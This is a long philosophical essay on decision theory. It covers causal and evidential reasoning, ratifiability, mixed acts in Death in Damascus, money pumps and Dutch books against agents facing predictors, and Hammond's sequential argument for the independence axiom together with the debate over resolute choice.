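Skyrms proves that a causal reasoner who knows it will maximize expected utility, and knows what it will choose after anything it might learn, must be certain of choosing an act that is ratifiable now. He then describes a "mean demon" against whom neither of two acts is ratifiable. If the agent has no mixed policies available, no consistent set of initial probabilities fits it.

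With a friendly predictor, too many acts are ratifiable. Skyrms's "nice demon" gives the agent 1 for the first act or 2 for the second if it predicted that act correctly, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent starts out 90 percent confident that the demon predicted the first act. On the causal valuation, the first act is worth 0.9 and the second 0.2, so the agent does the first and gets 1. Learning that it will do so only confirms the choice. On the evidential valuation, the acts are worth 1 and 2, so an evidential agent does the second and gets 2.

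### Death in Damascus

Much of the debate about mixed acts concerns Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. It is Ahmed's two-city example without the coin offer. Choosing either city is evidence that you should have chosen the other. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986), Harper turns the story into a zero-sum game in which meeting Death is worth −100 and a reprieve 0, and he lets you use a hidden coin. Going to each city with probability 1/2 then guarantees an expected utility of −50 and is the only ratifiable act.

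Harper's rule is to choose, among the ratifiable acts, one with the highest causal value. He argues that needing a mixed act to satisfy the rule is no worse than needing mixed strategies to solve a zero-sum game, which nobody considers a flaw in game theory. He suggests that the agent may not even need a coin to randomize, because a deliberator equally torn between the two cities has become a chance device and is equally likely to pick either one if circumstances force a choice.

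Causal theorists also have a good reason for holding the forecast fixed. Schwarz's textbook describes a friend who has seen inside the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whatever she saw, she would tell you to take both. In the game with Omega, a friend who had seen Omega play c would tell you to play b, and one who had seen d would tell you to play a. Neither would recommend the coin. You don't know Omega's move, but a causal theorist will say that the credence q already accounts for this.

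Harper adds that game theorists make the same assumption when two players move independently. In one of his games, your first row gives you 3 if the opponent chooses the left column and 0 if they choose the right, while your second row gives you 10 or 2. You are sure that the opponent will choose left if you choose the first row and right if you choose the second. Evidential theory therefore values the rows at 3 and 2 and recommends the first, even though the second is better in both columns. Harper considers this a plain mistake, and his case is strong for players who move independently. But if the opponent reads your policy before moving, agents who play the first row get 3 and those who play the second get 2. Causal theorists reply that the first group merely had better options. Schwarz compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but not because they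 fly business class.

Against Omega, the causal theorist who can mix freely loses nothing, since the stable point at 3/7 is also where V is highest. This is partly luck. The agent is indifferent between its own moves at the stable point, while Omega is indifferent between its moves at the best policy, and the two points coincide because the payoff table is symmetric. Harper also considers a bonus of 5 for staying in Damascus, and says that deliberation still settles on a 1/2 probability of staying. That is still the mixture with the best guarantee, worth −47.5. But if your credence that Death is in Damascus equals your probability of staying, the two options look equally good only when that probability is 0.525.

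In another of Harper's examples, which he takes from Skyrms, the gap affects how much money you can expect to win. You choose one of three shells and keep what is under it. A predictor who expects you to choose shell 1 puts ten cents there and nothing elsewhere. If it expects shell 2, it puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If it expects shell 3, it puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure choice, so the causal theorist seems limited to ten cents. Harper answers that choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable. If the predictor's forecasts follow the same odds but are independent of your random draw, this mixture is worth $73.33 on average. A policy-level reasoner would instead choose shell 2 with probability 13/27, or about 0.48, and shell 3 otherwise, and would expect $82.59. A causal reasoner can't stay at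 those odds, because shell 2 then looks worth about $109 and shell 3 only about $59.

### Paying for the coin

In Ahmed's version of the story, the agent must pay a fee to use the coin. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation with survival worth 10 and a fee of Δ. If r is your credence that Death is in Aleppo, going there is worth 10(1 − r), staying in Damascus is worth 10r, and using the coin is worth 5 − Δ. The first two values sum to 10, so one of them is always at least 5. A causal reasoner therefore never pays, however small the fee. An evidential reasoner who thinks Death nearly infallible values either city at about 0 and would pay almost 5. In the game with Omega, an agent that maximizes V would pay up to 9/7 to use a hidden coin, the difference between the 16/7 it gets with the coin and the 1 it gets from always playing b.

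The fee also defeats Harper's remedy. Once you settle on the coin, either city looks better than the coin by Δ, so no option is ratifiable. Harper calls such cases pathological and accepts that causal theory recommends nothing in them. Schwarz objects that a theory of choice should cover as many cases as possible. Suppose Death predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but his sister will kill you at once if you end up unsure what you will do. It seems sensible to pick a city and go, but neither choice is ratifiable.

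Lu defends refusing to pay for the coin. He argues that if Death can predict everything except a coin, Death's powers need an explanation, and that the intuition in favour of paying loses its force once we have that explanation. But if the story is true as told, paying still leads to far fewer deaths, so this defence depends on doubting the story.

Kment starts from another of Ahmed's cases, in which you are certain of determinism and must either raise your arm or not. Raising it wins $10 if the past and the laws of nature have already settled that you won't, and otherwise loses $1. Keeping it down wins $1 if they have settled that you won't raise it, and otherwise loses $10. Causal theory in its usual form recommends raising your arm, since that pays more whatever the past was like, but you are then certain to lose $1. Kment proposes using the evidential valuation on the assumption that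 facts beyond your influence determine your act, and the causal valuation on the assumption that they don't, then weighting the two by your credence in each assumption.

In Omega's game with equal weights and q = 1/2, the weighted average is 1 for always playing a, 1.75 for always playing b and 2.125 for the even mixture. Independence over policies fails again. It would fail at any positive weight on the evidential value, because that value is not linear in the probability of playing a, and adding the linear causal value cannot make it so.

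### Evaluating a lottery and finding out which one you face

In the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, the post's author separates the question of how to evaluate a given probability distribution over outcomes from the question of which distribution each action leads to. In his view, the independence axiom concerns the first question, and causal, evidential, functional and updateless decision theorists disagree about the second. He says one can combine any answer to the first with any answer to the second.

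He is right as a matter of logic, and Omega's game is an example. The causal and evidential agents have the same outcome utilities and both take expectations, yet only one has values that are linear over policies. But the distinction weakens the part of his own post that cites work on updateless agents as support for dropping independence. Insofar as that work is about which lottery an agent's policy leads to, it is not evidence about how to evaluate the lottery.

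The two questions are easy to confuse. The post's main example is an agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth, so it bets differently when gains compound than when they add up. The author counts this as a violation of independence. A commenter replied that an agent with a fixed utility function, the logarithm of final wealth, would adjust its bets in much the same way, because the same bet leads to different final wealth in the two settings. The author answered that the two agents differ when gains add up, since only the log-utility agent stays averse to risk. They disagreed about whether the agent's evaluation had changed or only its circumstances.

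Someone who sees only an agent's choices among policies may be unable to settle such a dispute. The absent-minded driver values continuing with probability p at 4p − 3p². A second man has a perfect memory and only one exit ahead of him. Exiting leads to the disastrous area and continuing leads to the motel. He evaluates lotteries by a quadratic rule, one of the alternatives to expected utility that the post lists. He imagines drawing twice from the lottery and scores the pair 0 for two disasters, 1 for two motels and 2 for one of each. His value for continuing with probability p is 2 × 2p(1 − p) + p², which is also 4p − 3p². Both men therefore rank all values of p identically and choose 2/3, although only the absent-minded driver satisfies independence over outcomes.

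## Money pumps when the predictor can foresee the trades

The participant who proposed Omega's game also tried to run the penny pump on an agent playing it. The agent's policy is always to play b, and it has no hidden coin of its own. For a fee of 0.1 units of utility, a trader offers to toss a fair coin and switch the agent to a if it lands heads. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers to switch the agent back to b for another 0.1. The agent prefers the even mixture to b, and b to a, so it seems that it should pay both times and end up back at b, 0.2 units worse off. The participant thought that the agent would pay for the toss and then decline the second offer.

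Whether that is right depends on what Omega knows when it moves. Assume the trader does not influence Omega and Omega correctly forecasts which offers the agent will accept.

### The pump with a hidden coin and with a shown coin

If Omega foresees the agent's whole plan but not the coin, the agent has three plans to compare. An agent that refuses the toss plays b, Omega plays d, and the agent gets 1. An agent that accepts and keeps a after heads plays the even mixture, which is worth 2, so it gets 1.9 after the fee. An agent that accepts but switches back to b after heads plays b however the coin lands. Omega foresees this and plays d, so the agent gets 1, minus 0.1 for the toss and an average of 0.05 for switching back, which leaves 0.85.

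If Omega also sees the coin, only the middle plan changes in value. The even mixture is then worth only 0.5, so keeping a gives the agent 0.4 after the fee.

| Plan | Hidden coin | Shown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the toss | 1 | 1 |
| Accept, keep a after heads | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Accept, switch back to b after heads | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The participant was right about the hidden coin, because the agent pays 0.1 once for something worth more. When the coin is shown, the agent refuses the toss. Paying both fees is 0.15 worse than refusing in either column, so an agent that chooses the best plan in its column never pays both. The agent loses money only if it values the toss as if Omega couldn't see the coin and then values the switch back as if Omega could.

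An agent that is unsure which column applies isn't exposed to a money pump either. Let s be the probability that Omega sees the coin. Accepting and keeping a is worth 1.9 − 1.5s, which beats refusing when s is below 0.6 and beats switching back when s is below 0.7. So an agent whose s is low enough to accept will also keep a.

The agent might also learn after the toss whether Omega saw it. The best plan after accepting is then to switch back only if the coin landed heads and Omega saw it. This plan is worth 0.85s + 1.9(1 − s), so the agent should accept whenever s is below 6/7. Such an agent will sometimes pay both fees and end up with b, but only because a favourable gamble turned out badly.

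### What Omega knows at the second offer

Another participant objected that the pump fails only because Omega can't base its move on a forecast of the agent's second decision. If Omega could, it would know that the agent had kept a, and the agent would want b back. The first participant answered that Omega doesn't know how the coin landed but does know the agent's policy, which is to play a after heads and b after tails.

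The answer describes the hidden-coin case more accurately than the objection does. Omega knows that the agent will refuse the second offer if the trader makes it, but not whether the trader will make it, because that depends on the coin. Omega therefore has to choose one move for both results of the flip.

The agent would act differently if Omega couldn't forecast the second decision. Suppose Omega expects the agent to accept the toss and stop there, and so plays c. After heads, a gives the agent 0 and b gives it 4, so it should pay to switch back to b. It then plays b against c however the coin lands, and gets 4 minus average fees of 0.15, or 3.85. After heads, the agent pays to undo the toss it paid for and finishes with its original policy, as the victim of a money pump would, but it has almost quadrupled its payoff.

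A definition of a money pump has to exclude this case. *Money pumping*, a post on LessWrong, calls a pump strong if it returns both parties to the same situation they started in, so the exploiter can repeat it immediately. A weak pump returns them to the situation they would have been in without any trades, though some lotteries may have been resolved along the way. The penny pump for the Allais preferences is weak, because the die roll happens between the two trades. The agent that outwitted the short-sighted Omega holds b again, but Omega is now playing c, whereas it would have played d without the trades. The "situation" must therefore include the predictor's reply as well as what the agent holds.

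The agent prefers b to a because Omega would answer b with d and a with c. With a hidden coin, the agent's choice after heads is between two plans, playing a after heads and b after tails or playing b after both, rather than between a and b alone. It compared the same plans before the toss, and its ranking hasn't changed, so the preferences that seemed to make it exploitable don't conflict. The Allais pump has no predictor. The second participant pointed out that there is no particular reason for a choice between $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000 to depend on whether somebody simply offered it or it followed a die roll of 34 or less.

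A money pump tests an axiom only if the predictor has the same information at every offer. If the predictor knows more at one offer than at another, "a" and "b" stand for different lotteries at the two offers, so an agent can rank them differently without being inconsistent.

### Refusing after heads

Refusing the trade leaves the agent worse off after heads, which the table does not show. With a hidden coin, Omega has foreseen the plan and will play c. After heads, the agent that keeps a gets 0, although it could pay 0.1 to get b, which yields 4 against c. It refuses because the policy of refusing is worth 1.9 on average, all of it from what happens after tails.

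After heads, neither pure choice is ratifiable for a causal reasoner. If q is its credence that Omega plays c, keeping a is worth 4 − 4q and switching back to b is worth 0.9 + 3q, so it prefers b when q is above about 0.44. If it expects to keep a, it expects Omega to play c, so it prefers b. If it expects to switch back, it expects Omega to have foreseen b on both sides of the coin and to play d, so it prefers a. Another hidden coin would let it settle on a mixed choice, but an agent that already had one would have had no reason to pay for the toss.

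An evidential reasoner does have a stable choice after heads, which is to pay to switch back. It treats keeping a as evidence that Omega plays c, which makes a worth 0, and switching back as evidence that Omega plays d, which makes switching back worth 0.9. If it doesn't look ahead, it will accept the toss to get the 1.9 and then undo it after heads, losing 0.15 on average. It switches because it has seen the coin land, though Omega's information hasn't changed. If it does look ahead, it will refuse the toss and get 1, which avoids the pump but gives up the gain of 0.9. To collect that gain, an agent has to judge the second offer by the value of the whole plan, as an updateless agent or a resolute chooser would.

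### A bet that causal reasoners lose

Causal reasoners value mixed policies linearly, so they satisfy independence over policies, but a good predictor can still exploit them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale called the Adversarial Offer. A buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

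Whichever box he buys has a 25 percent chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average and he loses 25 cents of the $1 he pays. An evidential reasoner therefore buys neither box. A causal reasoner estimates each box's chance of being full without treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 is then full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. The two probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so he must consider at least one box at least 50 percent likely to be full. He values that box at $1.50 or more, expects a profit of at least 50 cents, and buys it. After buying it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

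An average loss may not persuade a causal theorist, because the two camps disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier offer that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and he can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

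On Monday the buyer thinks about Tuesday's purchase as he would about any other future event. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose 25 cents, and he pays 20 cents to avoid it. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

The order of the offers matters. If the seller sold him a box and then charged him a fee to undo the sale, a buyer who foresaw this might never buy the box. If she asks for the fee first, as the dean did with the professorships, his foresight gives him a reason to pay it. His decision theory on Monday hardly matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he would also pay if he reasoned evidentially on Monday but knew that he would reason causally on Tuesday.

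The seller knows something the buyer doesn't, which may seem unfair. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, an exploiter must not rely on such knowledge, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer meet this condition by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside. She then knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, and he still loses. The scheme also meets a weaker condition that Gustafsson attributes to Briggs, which allows the exploiter to know more than the victim as long as she behaves as he expects.

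### Can the buyer avoid being predictable?

The seller can profit with any accuracy above one half if she puts the right sum in the boxes, which weakens the objection a causal theorist might make that nobody could predict him well enough. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in each box she expects the buyer to leave. He will value at least one box at $1.05 or more and buy it. She pays out on 45 percent of sales, which costs her an average of about 95 cents a sale, so she keeps about 5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, over some 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

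Neal, a causal theorist, argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that moderately good prediction is feasible, and he describes ways to set up the problem with present-day methods, using statistical patterns in how people choose. He doubts that the same methods could produce Newcomb insurance, a variant with more than one decision.

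The Adversarial Offer may also be harder to set up using statistical predictions than Newcomb's problem. A buyer who guesses which box the seller expects him to take has a reason to take the other one, whereas a participant who guesses the prediction in Newcomb's problem has no causal reason to change his mind, since taking both boxes pays more either way. This limits how well the seller can do against shrewd buyers, but a buyer has to outguess her about half the time to avoid exploitation altogether.

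Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would help him more. If the seller expects him to buy one of the boxes and he picks between them at random, he has an even chance of getting the full one and gains 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory never gives him a positive reason to toss the coin. It allows him to toss it when he thinks the boxes are equally good, but it also allows him to break the tie by taking the first box in alphabetical order.

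The seller can deter even a buyer who likes to toss coins if she can see him do it and empty both boxes when he does. Tossing the coin then causes him to lose the money, so he goes back to choosing a box himself. Leaving both boxes empty whenever she *predicts* a toss would not be enough, because a buyer who thought she expected a toss would conclude that the boxes were probably empty and buy neither.

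*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a version in which the predictor simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't buy. If the simulation buys neither, the predictor chooses a box at random. If the buyer and the simulation can randomize independently, the best policy is to buy a box at random, which is worth 50 cents on average because they pick different boxes half the time. If they can't, the best policy is to buy nothing.

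This case has the same structure as Omega's game. Always buying box 1 is worth −$1, as is always buying box 2, and buying nothing is worth $0. A buyer who ranks policies by their value prefers buying nothing to either box, but prefers an even mixture of the boxes to buying nothing. These preferences violate independence over policies, but a buyer who acts on them makes money in this case.

### Changing causal theory to avoid the loss

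In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is the right choice. He says that Oesterheld and Conitzer's "orthodox" causal theory evaluates the boxes using the buyer's credences from before deliberation. Schwarz prefers a version in which the right option must have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. No option meets this condition, because a buyer who settles on box 1 thinks that box 2 is probably full, and a buyer who settles on buying nothing thinks that both boxes are probably full.

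Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will resolve, he makes a profit on average, does better than an evidential reasoner who buys nothing, and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box in this case, but he has some sympathy for the view that no option is rationally recommended. So his version no longer recommends a losing choice, but it gives the buyer a profitable course of action only if he has something equivalent to a hidden coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also gives recommendations for agents who expect others to predict them.

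They consider a version of causal theory in which the buyer evaluates whole policies and does on Tuesday whatever he would have committed to on Monday. On Monday, refusing both offers is plainly better than paying 20 cents, so he avoids the certain loss. But without Monday's offer, he has no earlier decision to follow, and he still buys a box.

The policy version also makes advice depend on trivial events. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The policy version recommends taking one box on Saturday, because on Thursday you would have wanted to commit to doing so in order to affect the scan. If you had no decision to make about the peppermint, the scan would come before your first decision, and the policy version would recommend taking both boxes.

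In another proposal, the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the one that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 under another, so he buys neither. This prevents the loss, but he no longer maximizes expected utility with a single probability distribution. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, offers a similar defence in a related case, the Frustrater. The agent can take one of two boxes that together contain $100, or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected the agent to take a box, it put all the money in the other box. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, it split the money evenly between the boxes. Ordinary causal theory always values at least one box at $50 or more, so it rejects the envelope. Solomon replaces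 expected utility with Lara Buchak's rule, which gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. If a chance p gets a weight of p², and the agent has credence 1/2 that the prediction was the envelope and 1/4 for each box, each box is worth $31.25 and the agent takes the envelope.

Under the same rule, a box in the Adversarial Offer with an even chance of containing $3 is worth 3 × 1/4 − 1, or −25 cents, after its $1 price, so the buyer declines. But once he is confident of declining, he should think that the seller probably foresaw it and filled both boxes. If her errors are evenly divided, each box now has a 7/8 chance of being full. Even a cautious buyer values that at about $1.30 after paying for it, so he wants to buy after all. Solomon acknowledges the same limit in the Frustrater, where an agent who is sure enough that the predictor expected the envelope will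 want a box. Buchak's rule also permits the Allais choices, so a buyer who uses it to escape the predictor gives up independence over outcomes.

### When the predictor's information does stay fixed

A causal theorist can also accept that his judgments on Monday and Tuesday conflict, but deny that this is a fault. In Newcomb's problem, causal reasoners would pay before the scan to commit themselves to taking one box, yet they take both after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't object to this change of mind, because the agent can no longer influence the contents of the boxes after the scan. But the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the prediction was made on Sunday. The only change is that when the time comes to buy, he stops treating his purchase as evidence about the boxes.

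The prediction behind the boxes is the same at both offers, so the sale passes the test that the attempted pump on Omega's opponent failed. The sale tests whether the causal buyer's choices on different days are consistent. It is not an argument against independence, which he satisfies over policies on Tuesday. Causal theorists may not be alone in this inconsistency. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind such charges imply that every decision theory satisfying a certain pair of attractive postulates is inconsistent.

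Adding a bet to an existing problem can also change what the predictor has to predict. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a forum post that predates Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, claims that one can construct a Dutch book against causal reasoners whose expectations differ from the evidential ones. A causal theorist could object to any such construction if the predictor made its forecast for a problem without the extra bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this objection by telling the buyer all the rules in advance.

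In a case from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, which Schwarz discusses in the same post, the predictor also foresees the trade. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. The predictor has put nothing in the box it predicts you will end up with, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one before. Suppose you take A. If you expect to keep it, you think B contains $100 and A contains nothing. If you expect to swap, you think A contains the debt and B contains nothing. Either way B seems $100 better, so a causal reasoner pays $60 to swap. If the predictor was right, the causal reasoner loses $60, while an evidential reasoner keeps A and breaks even.

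Schwarz answers that the set-up favours evidential reasoners. Of two people whom the predictor expects to start with A, the one who will keep it finds it empty, while the one who will swap it finds a debt inside. Causal theorists usually make the same reply about Newcomb's problem, that evidential reasoners do better only because they had better options. But A contains a debt only because the predictor expects its owner to pay for the swap, and a person who compared whole plans before choosing a box would plan not to pay.

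## The sequential argument for independence and the option of keeping to a plan

Planning not to pay is easier than refusing once the offer arrives and looks attractive. The general argument that rationality requires independence depends on whether a rational person may refuse just because she planned to. This question arises even without a predictor.

### Hammond's result

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from two principles about decisions made in stages. *Dynamic consistency* requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best at the outset. *Decision-tree separability*, which Hammond called "consequentialism", requires each choice to depend only on what is still possible from that point on. Ihor Kendiukhov, who published *On The Independence Axiom* on March 8, 2026, considers this the best argument for the axiom, although he rejects the conclusion. It goes as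 follows:

1. An agent prefers A to B, so it would pick A if that were the whole decision.
2. Now let a chance event come first. With probability p the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets C. When the agent faces the choice, C is no longer possible, and what remains is the decision in step 1. By separability, it picks A.
3. By dynamic consistency, the agent does what it judged best beforehand. So before the chance event, it ranked no plan above "pick A if the choice comes up".
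4. That plan leads to A with probability p and C otherwise. The rival plan leads to B with probability p and C otherwise. If the agent judges plans by the lotteries they lead to, it ranks the first lottery at least as high as the second, whatever C is.

These steps rule out only a reversal, in which the agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A. They allow an agent to prefer A to B and be indifferent between the mixtures. Gustafsson rules out this case too by taking a small sum away from A, leaving A⁻, which the agent still prefers to B. The mixture containing A⁻ is worse than the one containing A, because it gives the same chance of a worse outcome. Since the agent is indifferent between the mixtures containing A and B, it prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A⁻. It also prefers A⁻ to B, so this is a reversal.

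### A tree with numbers

In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 1/3 chance of nothing produces the second pair, so her preferences violate independence.

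Suppose she holds a ticket that depends on the roll of a die. If the die shows 1 to 4, she gets a coin toss that pays $3 million on heads. If it shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. Before the roll, a trader offers to seal the ticket for $100 so that she can't exchange it. If she leaves it unsealed and the die shows 1 to 4, the trader will offer her $1 million in exchange for the coin toss. She knows all this in advance.

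```
Before the roll
├─ Pay $100 to seal the ticket
│    ├─ 1 to 4 (probability 2/3): coin toss for $3M, less $100
│    └─ 5 or 6 (probability 1/3): nothing, less $100
└─ Leave it unsealed
     ├─ 1 to 4 (probability 2/3): the trader offers $1M
     │    ├─ Swap: $1M
     │    └─ Refuse: coin toss for $3M
     └─ 5 or 6 (probability 1/3): nothing
```

Her favourite plan is to refuse both offers, which gives her a 1/3 chance of $3 million for free. She ranks paying for the seal second, since $100 is too little to change her preference between the lotteries. She ranks leaving the ticket unsealed and then swapping last, because it gives her a 2/3 chance of $1 million. But if the die shows 3, she will prefer a sure million to a coin toss.

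### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A *naive* chooser adopts the plan she likes best without asking whether she will follow it. She leaves the ticket unsealed, intending to refuse the swap, and then accepts it when the die shows 3. She pays nothing, but she carries out the plan she ranked last. A naive chooser with the Allais preferences would also lose money to the penny pump, because she would pay to move the switch without asking whether she would later pay to move it back.

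A *sophisticated* chooser predicts her own later choices and plans around them. She knows she would accept the swap, so she treats an unsealed ticket as a 2/3 chance of $1 million and pays $100 for the seal.

A *resolute* chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out without re-evaluating it. She refuses both offers and keeps her $100, but she accepts a 1/3 chance of turning down a million dollars and then getting nothing.

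Kendiukhov originally wrote that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never make a plan that they will later abandon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in the comments that a money pump, as usually defined, need not involve a series of accepted trades. The sophisticated ticket holder makes only one trade, but she knowingly pays $100 for a lottery she could have kept for free. Kendiukhov agreed and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

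Another commenter claimed that a trader could take money from a sophisticated chooser without limit. In the example, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if she foresees that he will pay her $100 in town, and he knows he won't pay once he is safe. If he values his life at $1 million, he will give a trader $999,999 in return for a promise to give him $100.01 if he pays the driver, because he would then gain a cent by paying her. The trader then offers him two cents for not paying, so that he again prefers not to pay, and sells him a new incentive for another $999,999. But the traveller buys the first promise only because he doesn't expect the offer of two cents. Someone pointed out in reply that any agent can lose repeatedly if it keeps being wrong about what comes next, and the commenter conceded that the scheme would work only a limited number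 of times.

Kendiukhov also said, in answer to a question, that sophisticated choosers satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability. If they satisfied both in the sense that Hammond's argument requires, they would also satisfy independence. The ticket holder carries out the plan she adopts, but the argument requires her to carry out the plan she ranks highest. She pays $100 because she knows she wouldn't carry out that plan.

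### The case for giving up separability

Hammond's two principles together entail independence, but Kendiukhov mainly argues that dynamic consistency alone is enough to avoid exploitation. The trader profits from people who will depart from their best plan or pay to stop themselves from doing so. A resolute chooser does neither, so she can safely violate independence if she is willing to violate separability. Kendiukhov compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to derive from the other postulates for about two thousand years before discovering consistent geometries without it.

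Edward McClennen set out the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent evaluates the whole decision tree before any uncertainty is resolved, then carries out the best plan step by step. Kendiukhov considers this no stranger than honouring a commitment that has become disadvantageous. A defender can also point out that the ticket holder benefits from having a plan. If the die shows 3 and she refuses the swap, she has an even chance of $3 million. Without the plan, she would have paid $100 for the seal at the outset and had a one-in-three chance.

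Mark Machina's 1989 argument against separability concerns a mother who can give a treat to either Abigail or Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. This violates independence, which implies that an even mixture of two equally good options is as good as either. Suppose the coin lands heads, which means the treat goes to Abigail. If the mother considered only what was still possible, she would face her original decision again and want another toss, however many times she had already tossed. Yet it seems rational for her to give Abigail the treat, because Benjamin could have won the toss.

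Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. This reading of the mother's case is convincing, but the ticket holder may care only about the money.

One of Kendiukhov's commenters objected that violating separability also means choosing an option that satisfies your preferences less well than another you could have chosen. Being vulnerable to a money pump is bad for essentially the same reason, so the commenter found it odd to insist on avoiding money pumps while giving up separability. However, the sophisticated ticket holder ends up $100 poorer than if she had refused both offers, whatever the die and the coin show. The resolute one ends up poorer than if she had swapped when the coin lands tails, but $2 million richer when it lands heads.

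### Gustafsson's dilemma

*Money-Pump Arguments* has a chapter against resolute choice, which Thornley summarized for Kendiukhov as a dilemma. If the ticket holder still prefers $1 million to her coin toss when the trader offers the swap, she acts against her own preference by refusing. If she no longer prefers the million, her preferences have changed, and avoiding the pump doesn't defend her original ones.

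Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. The outcomes already describe everything the ticket holder cares about, so if she prefers the million all things considered, she has no reason to refuse it. He rejects the argument that she should keep to her plan because she is better off than she would have been without one. That comparison may have been a good reason to adopt the plan, but her alternative is now a sure million, which she prefers to what the plan gives her.

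Suppose instead that adopting the plan makes her prefer the coin toss. Gustafsson replies that if an agent must change its preferences to escape exploitation, this counts against the original preferences. Changing them is also an extra option that belongs in the decision tree, and the trader can attach a cost to it. If the cost is high enough, she won't change her preferences, and the pump works as before. He makes the same point about plans that an agent can't abandon. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were separate options. The ticket holder already has an option of this kind, since the seal prevents her from swapping, and the trader charges $100 for it.

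She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, and so prefer "coin toss, having kept my plan" to "$1 million, having broken it". Gustafsson considers this irrational because having once decided to do something doesn't by itself give her a reason to do it now. He says the same of someone who refuses a trade because she hates being money-pumped, since by the time she could complete the pump, she has already lost the chance to keep the original item for free and should treat it as a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally prefer, and so departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. This defence of independence has to rule out caring about certain things, even though the axioms were supposed to apply whatever an agent cares about.

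*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit resolute choosers but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality in action is a local requirement rather than a global one. Gustafsson has to show something stronger, that it would be irrational for the ticket holder to keep to her plan. He assumes that a combination of preferences is irrational if it could force someone to violate a requirement of rationality, and if resolute choice were permissible, nothing would force her to pay for the seal.

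### A preference over whole trajectories

Kendiukhov told Thornley that an agent can escape both sides of the dilemma if its preferences have always been about whole trajectories. His example was again the agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. At every stage, it prefers whatever strategy gives its whole trajectory the highest growth rate, so it never acts against this preference or changes it. In his view, it seems to act against its preferences only if one assumes that its real preferences are those of an expected-utility maximizer at that point in the tree.

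The ticket holder could similarly say that she prefers the coin toss after the die shows 3, because it belongs to the better overall plan, and that she would take the million only if she were offered the same choice without a die roll. One commenter wondered in what sense a person who keeps choosing this way prefers the million, and another replied that she would choose it in a one-shot decision. This makes her preferences coherent, but her choice between the same two prizes now depends on a risk that has already passed, which separability forbids. Her answer to the dilemma assumes that separability is false, so it cannot also serve as an argument against separability.

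The growth-maximizing agent may not be a case of resolute choice. One commenter noted that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their original plans. To show that this agent violates separability, Kendiukhov would need a decision tree in which the agent keeps to its plan even though evaluating its options afresh at some later point would favor departing from it. The commenter found no such case in the post.

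Another commenter disliked resolute choice because it treats the moment when the agent fixes its strategy as special. In a puzzle that moment is the start of the game, but elsewhere it is harder to say when a decision begins. If the ticket holder first thinks about her options after the die has landed on 3, she has no earlier plan to keep and should presumably take the million.

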